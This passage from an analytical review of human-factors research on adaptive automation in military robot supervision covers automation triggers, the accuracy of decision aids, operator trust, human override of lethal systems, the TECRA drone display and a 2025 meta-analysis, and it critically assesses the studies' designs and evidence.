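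But the system raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun attributed this to automation improving performance, which made the criteria for lowering the level harder to meet. Like the Robotic NCO trigger, the rule was designed to adapt but tended to leave people with a lot of help. In a second experiment, the researchers made the level easier to lower. People then spent more time at lower levels, and they still analysed images faster and more accurately than with fixed automation.

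These results seemed to favor adapting to performance, but the number and timing of the changes varied widely, both between people and for the same person. That variation prompted the 2013 comparison with time-based changes, which were made about as often as the performance-based changes in an earlier experiment. Ruff and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two methods.

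Even so, the performance-based group had more changes in automation level. If changes keep people alert, that group should have had an advantage beyond any benefit from better timing, yet it did not perform detectably better. The experiment was too small to settle whether timing matters. Earlier findings that adaptive automation outperformed fixed automation cannot settle it either, because the two differ both in whether the level changes and in what causes it to change.

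Ruff and colleagues recommended a *yoked* design as the next step. Each operator whose performance controls the automation has a partner who receives the same changes at the same times, however well the partner is doing. Both get the same amount of help and the same number of interruptions, so if the first operator does better, the likely reason is that the help suited that person's needs.

The static condition in the Robotic NCO experiment came close to this by accident, since help nearly always arrived at the same moment as in the adaptive condition. But the experiment lacked a trigger that separated operators who needed help from those who did not. A lower threshold would have separated them better. At the rates from the baseline experiment with 20 UAV targets, operators would have noticed none of the first four changes in about 39 per cent of missions. If only those operators had been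 helped, the researchers could have seen whether help was going to the right people.

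## Unreliable aids, trust and the step towards working systems, 2007 to 2026

Help is of little use if it is wrong, even when it goes to the right person. Target-recognition software makes mistakes, and an operator who has lost track of the map is less able to catch them. Parasuraman's group studied this problem first with a battlefield decision aid that involved no robots, and later with a mixed team of air and ground vehicles.

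### An aid that is usually right

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) showed participants a map of friendly units, enemy units and the friendly headquarters. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a suitable friendly unit to attack it.

The researchers compared four kinds of help. An information display listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between units, and left the choice to the participant. The other three aids made recommendations. One ranked all the pairings, one gave the top three, and one gave only the best. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

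*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* reports that when the aid was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than the information display did, and recommending the single best choice improved it most. Recommendations also sped up decisions. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the information display.

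This fits the group's reasoning that people who get information without a recommendation still have to weigh the options. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that people given a recommendation may stop thinking of options the aid has not presented. Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990 with an air-defence task. The comparison between recommendations and unranked lists is a little unequal, though, because an unranked list contains no wrong recommendation to follow.

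Under the group's design rule, designers can automate information work heavily but should automate decisions only up to a moderate level. These results support the first part more than the second, because even the mildest decision aid, the full ranked list, led people into errors when it was wrong.

Wrong recommendations also did more damage when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent, probably because people stop checking an aid that seldom fails.

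The more reliable aid can still be the better choice, even if each of its mistakes does more damage. Over 100 decisions, an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time makes 20 mistakes, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time makes 40. The more reliable aid's mistakes would have to be over twice as damaging on average to do more harm in total, and it also gives 20 more correct recommendations. But average accuracy is a poor guide if one of those 20 mistakes directs fire at friendly troops.

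### Who checks the recommendation?

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people, with an aid that recommended a single pairing. Participants had ten seconds for each decision and could press a button to see the distances the recommendation was based on. They made 50 decisions alone, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with one that was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect.

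The researchers had chosen two groups of 50 people with different variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and noradrenaline in the brain. The groups' average accuracy rose from 83.9 and 82.5 per cent when they worked alone to 89.9 and 87.6 per cent with the imperfect aid. The aid still helped overall, although some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone worked alone first.

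Both groups were less accurate when the aid was wrong than when it was right, but the first group coped better and checked recommendations more often. The finding about checking is probably more useful than the genetic one, because links between single genes and behaviour have often failed to replicate, and designers can make checking easier.

People are strongly tempted to accept a machine's suggestions in other tasks too. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey and others in which an aid diagnosed faults while participants also dealt with messages. The aid improved performance on both tasks, but about half the participants followed it when it gave a wrong diagnosis. With the most automated version, participants also did worse when they had to return to manual work.

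One remedy is to keep the recommendation but show the reasoning behind it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, with help from an automated aid whose advice was right 75 per cent of the time. They used the advice more accurately when the display showed how the aid had calculated it, but showing the aid's confidence level did not help.

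This fits the battlefield results quite well, because the display shows people the facts that a recommendation alone leaves out. But participants only had to choose between the aid's plan and one alternative. A real operator who rejects a recommendation may have to find a better plan among many, with less time.

### A person and an imperfect ATR

*Adaptive aiding of human–robot teaming* (de Visser and Parasuraman, 2011) again examined reliability in robot supervision. In the first experiment, people supervised air and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission, with an ATR of low, medium or high reliability. Overall, the person and the ATR together did better than either alone.

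This result is encouraging because operators must have used some of the ATR's correct answers and made up for some of its mistakes. If they had accepted everything it reported, they would have done only as well as the ATR alone, and if they had ignored it, they would have gained nothing from it. The result is consistent with the battlefield experiment, since an aid can improve the overall score and still mislead people when it is wrong.

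The second experiment compared missions with no ATR, static ATR, and adaptive ATR tied to task load. Participants had more trust and self-confidence, and a lower workload, with adaptive ATR than in the other two conditions. Tying help to task load avoids judging someone from four map changes, but it gives a struggling novice and a comfortable expert the same help, as the traffic-triggered aid for air traffic controllers did.

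Higher trust in an ATR is an improvement only if it better matches what the ATR can do. Suppose two operators give it the same high trust rating, but one accepts its clear identifications and rechecks the doubtful ones, while the other accepts everything. To see that only the first operator's trust is well matched, a researcher has to compare how often each accepts correct and incorrect identifications.

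De Visser and Parasuraman found that participants' trust rose, but this does not show that their trust was more justified. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, nevertheless says the adaptive aid matched participants' trust to its capabilities, but gives no measure of the match. Given the battlefield results, a rise in trust could equally be a sign of misplaced trust.

Trust may also depend on the order in which people encounter more and less competent robots. In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*, Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) had 12 people supervise one simulated armed UGV, which chose and fired on its own targets with low, medium or high competence. Participants who started with the least competent robot drove the better ones manually over longer distances than those who started with the most competent one.

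The researchers concluded that early experience of a poor robot had made people insensitive to later improvement. People had driven closer to the enemy to make up for bad shooting, and this may also have become a habit. With six possible orders and only 12 people, the evidence for either explanation is weak.

Oddly, participants in the same experiment got better at handling the worst robot but hardly improved with the middling one. The worst robot nearly always missed without their help, so they knew to step in. With the middling one, it was presumably harder to tell when to step in. Perhaps an aid that is usually right poses the same difficulty.

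### Keeping a person responsible

In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argued that a person must always be able to oversee and override lethal systems, because a system may be unsafe, may be about to fire on its own side or may face something it cannot handle, and because the commander's goals may change. They therefore expected full autonomy to be possible only for simple control functions.

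Those are good reasons to have a person who will notice the problem, but a person can be present and miss it. Final approval protects friendly troops only if the person keeps checking. In the battlefield experiment, participants always had the final choice and still followed bad advice.

The group wanted early adaptive systems to leave authority with the operator, either by asking permission to help or by announcing the help and allowing a veto. When the aid is unreliable, the choice between the two matters more than the group made clear. A busy soldier who misses a request for permission gets no help, but one who misses an announcement doesn't know that the ATR is now identifying targets and so has no reason to check them.

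Soldiers could avoid some of this by setting rules before the mission. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an adaptive aid for Army helicopter pilots, already allowed such rules and had passed simulator and flight tests. The group also wanted displays to adapt, for example by switching between text and graphics depending on whether a soldier was sitting in a vehicle or walking with a tablet.

The exception for crew safety lets the system carry out "specific tactical or safety responses" without permission, but the recommendation does not specify whether these include firing. Turning a vehicle away from danger and shooting at the threat both protect the crew, but only shooting risks killing friendly troops.

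### Would the triggers work in the field?

The group knew that trouble is slow to show in an operator's performance, and the Robotic NCO experiment shows how serious this would be in the field. Its software needed two and a half minutes to observe four map changes. If an operator notices half of all changes, an estimate of that rate based on four changes has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Halving that error would take 16 changes, or ten minutes at the same pace, twice the length of the mission.

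Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested measuring how well the soldier performs an existing task, such as answering the radio, instead of adding test events. That seems more practical, although a slow reply may have many causes besides overload.

It was also unclear which tasks to automate. Early modelling and simulation work in the Army programme suggested that soldiers' main duties severely limited their ability to supervise even one UV. The group was therefore developing an "automation matrix", which would list soldiers' tasks and possible ways to automate them. A simple formula would combine weights for a task's importance, its links to other tasks and its expected workload into one priority score. Such a score is convenient for planning, but it depends on the weights that someone chooses. For instance, a lethal decision might get a higher priority for automation because it is important,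 even though the group wanted to leave it to a person.

### The Adaptive Delegation Interface

Parasuraman and de Visser also worked with Perceptronics Solutions, a California company, on an interface that combined adaptive and adaptable automation. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues describe the design in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007). As in Playbook, the operator would start from a mission template and choose how much detail to leave to the automation. The templates would cover jobs such as reconnaissance or finding and destroying roadside bombs. Other panels would show the robots' condition, the images they collected and their messages.

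The system would identify the information the operator needed most. Because so many panels could overwhelm a person, the designers added a software assistant that would suggest the next step and point out urgent problems. Operators could turn the assistant off.

In the planned test, one person would supervise two UGVs and a surveillance helicopter as they cleared a route for a convoy. The researchers would add surprises such as an obstacle, a lost radio link or a mechanical failure. They particularly wanted to check whether the interface would increase workload or make switching tasks slow. By July 2007, they had developed one team behaviour, searching for roadside bombs, and a scenario based on it, but the paper has no test results.

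The plan was to connect the interface to MITPAS, the simulator used in the armed UGV experiment. Participants in that experiment were supposed to override the robot's targeting and firing only when they thought this would make the mission faster, a role quite different from the one in the 2007 recommendations. In the planned scenario, operators would also take over if the robots' autonomous functions threatened to delay the mission or make it fail. This arrangement largely left out the main reasons for human control given in the group's other paper, such as avoiding fire on friendly troops.

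### TECRA and the Raven drone

The next prototype got further because it dealt with a smaller problem. In *TECRA*, De Visser, LeGoullon and colleagues (2010) designed a display for an Army commander whose troops were flying a Raven, a small hand-launched drone. Two operators ran the drone while the commander watched its video elsewhere and talked to them by radio.

After about 50 hours of field observation, the researchers found that the radio was the worst bottleneck. Channels were crowded, messages went through other people, and the person the commander wanted was sometimes not there. TECRA put the video, a map, saved pictures and text messages on one screen. It had three layouts, for watching live video, reviewing old images and changing the route.

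The full design would switch layouts automatically according to the type of mission, critical events and the commander's habits. For example, if the operator set the drone to circle and turned on its left camera, the commander's screen would switch to the live-video layout. The software can detect such an event immediately, without the delay of measuring performance. The switch could still annoy a commander who was busy drawing a new route.

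A computer model that adds up the steps an expert must take predicted that the new display, TECRA, would cut almost five minutes from the nearly ten needed for three tasks. Six soldiers then saw the prototype and commented very positively on it. In the main test, 12 students watched drone video on both TECRA and the Army's existing display, without training on either. They had to spot buildings and answer typed questions about the drone.

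| Average result | Existing display | TECRA |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings detected (%) | 68 | 69 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly (%) | 38 | 92 |
| Time to answer an awareness question (seconds) | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Self-rated mental workload (0–100) | 45.2 | 41.7 |

The awareness score improved by a large margin, but the questions covered only the drone's speed, height, direction and next waypoint, which were all on the screen. A correct answer showed that a student could find a number quickly, which takes much less than understanding the mission. The lack of training may also have put the existing display at a greater disadvantage, since the researchers had designed TECRA to be easy for beginners. The students' main task was detecting buildings, and their performance on it did not differ significantly between the displays.

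De Visser and colleagues left the adaptive features for a later experiment, which was to compare no automation, static automation and adaptive automation. They also planned field tests with a real Raven. The 2010 results support using a better-organised screen to watch one drone, but provide no evidence about adaptive help or supervising several vehicles. The researchers nonetheless said TECRA had validated theories of how people work with automation.

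### The 2025 meta-analysis

Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 to estimate how much adaptive automation helps. The meta-analysis reports effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64 per cent of people in the comparison condition. Positive values in the table are improvements, so a positive value for workload means that workload fell.

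| Outcome | Effect size (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider; no figures given |

These gains are useful if they are right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting. Johnson combined studies that compared adaptive automation with static automation and studies that compared it with manual work. A system can beat manual work just because it automates something, as both kinds of ATR did in the Robotic NCO experiment. Johnson also included systems in which the operator made the changes, so the averages cannot show whether the operator or the system should make them.

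The numbers are difficult to check because Johnson does not list the 35 studies or give the promised figures for how much their results varied, and two studies cited for the workload finding are missing from the references. All three published confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be unlikely if the outcomes came from different sets of studies, as they presumably did. The effect sizes are best treated as rough indications.

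Johnson's comparison of triggers bears more directly on Parasuraman's work. Systems that responded to the operator's state, such as high workload, had the largest benefits, followed by those that responded to events. Systems triggered by poor performance, like the one that counted missed map changes, had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Johnson suggests that operators may dislike a machine taking over as soon as they make a mistake, and may worry about it happening again. But the paper gives no separate effect sizes for the three kinds of trigger, so the ranking is hard to assess.

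In the recent experiment with Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues used a workload model as the state-based trigger and found that it still mattered whether people could refuse the handoff. Even with a better trigger, someone must still decide who has authority over the automation.

There is even less evidence on whether adaptive automation preserves people's skills, one of the original hopes for it. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured long-term skill retention. Two had people do the task by hand after using the automation. One found no significant difference between adaptive and static help, and the other found that manual performance declined slightly after adaptive help.
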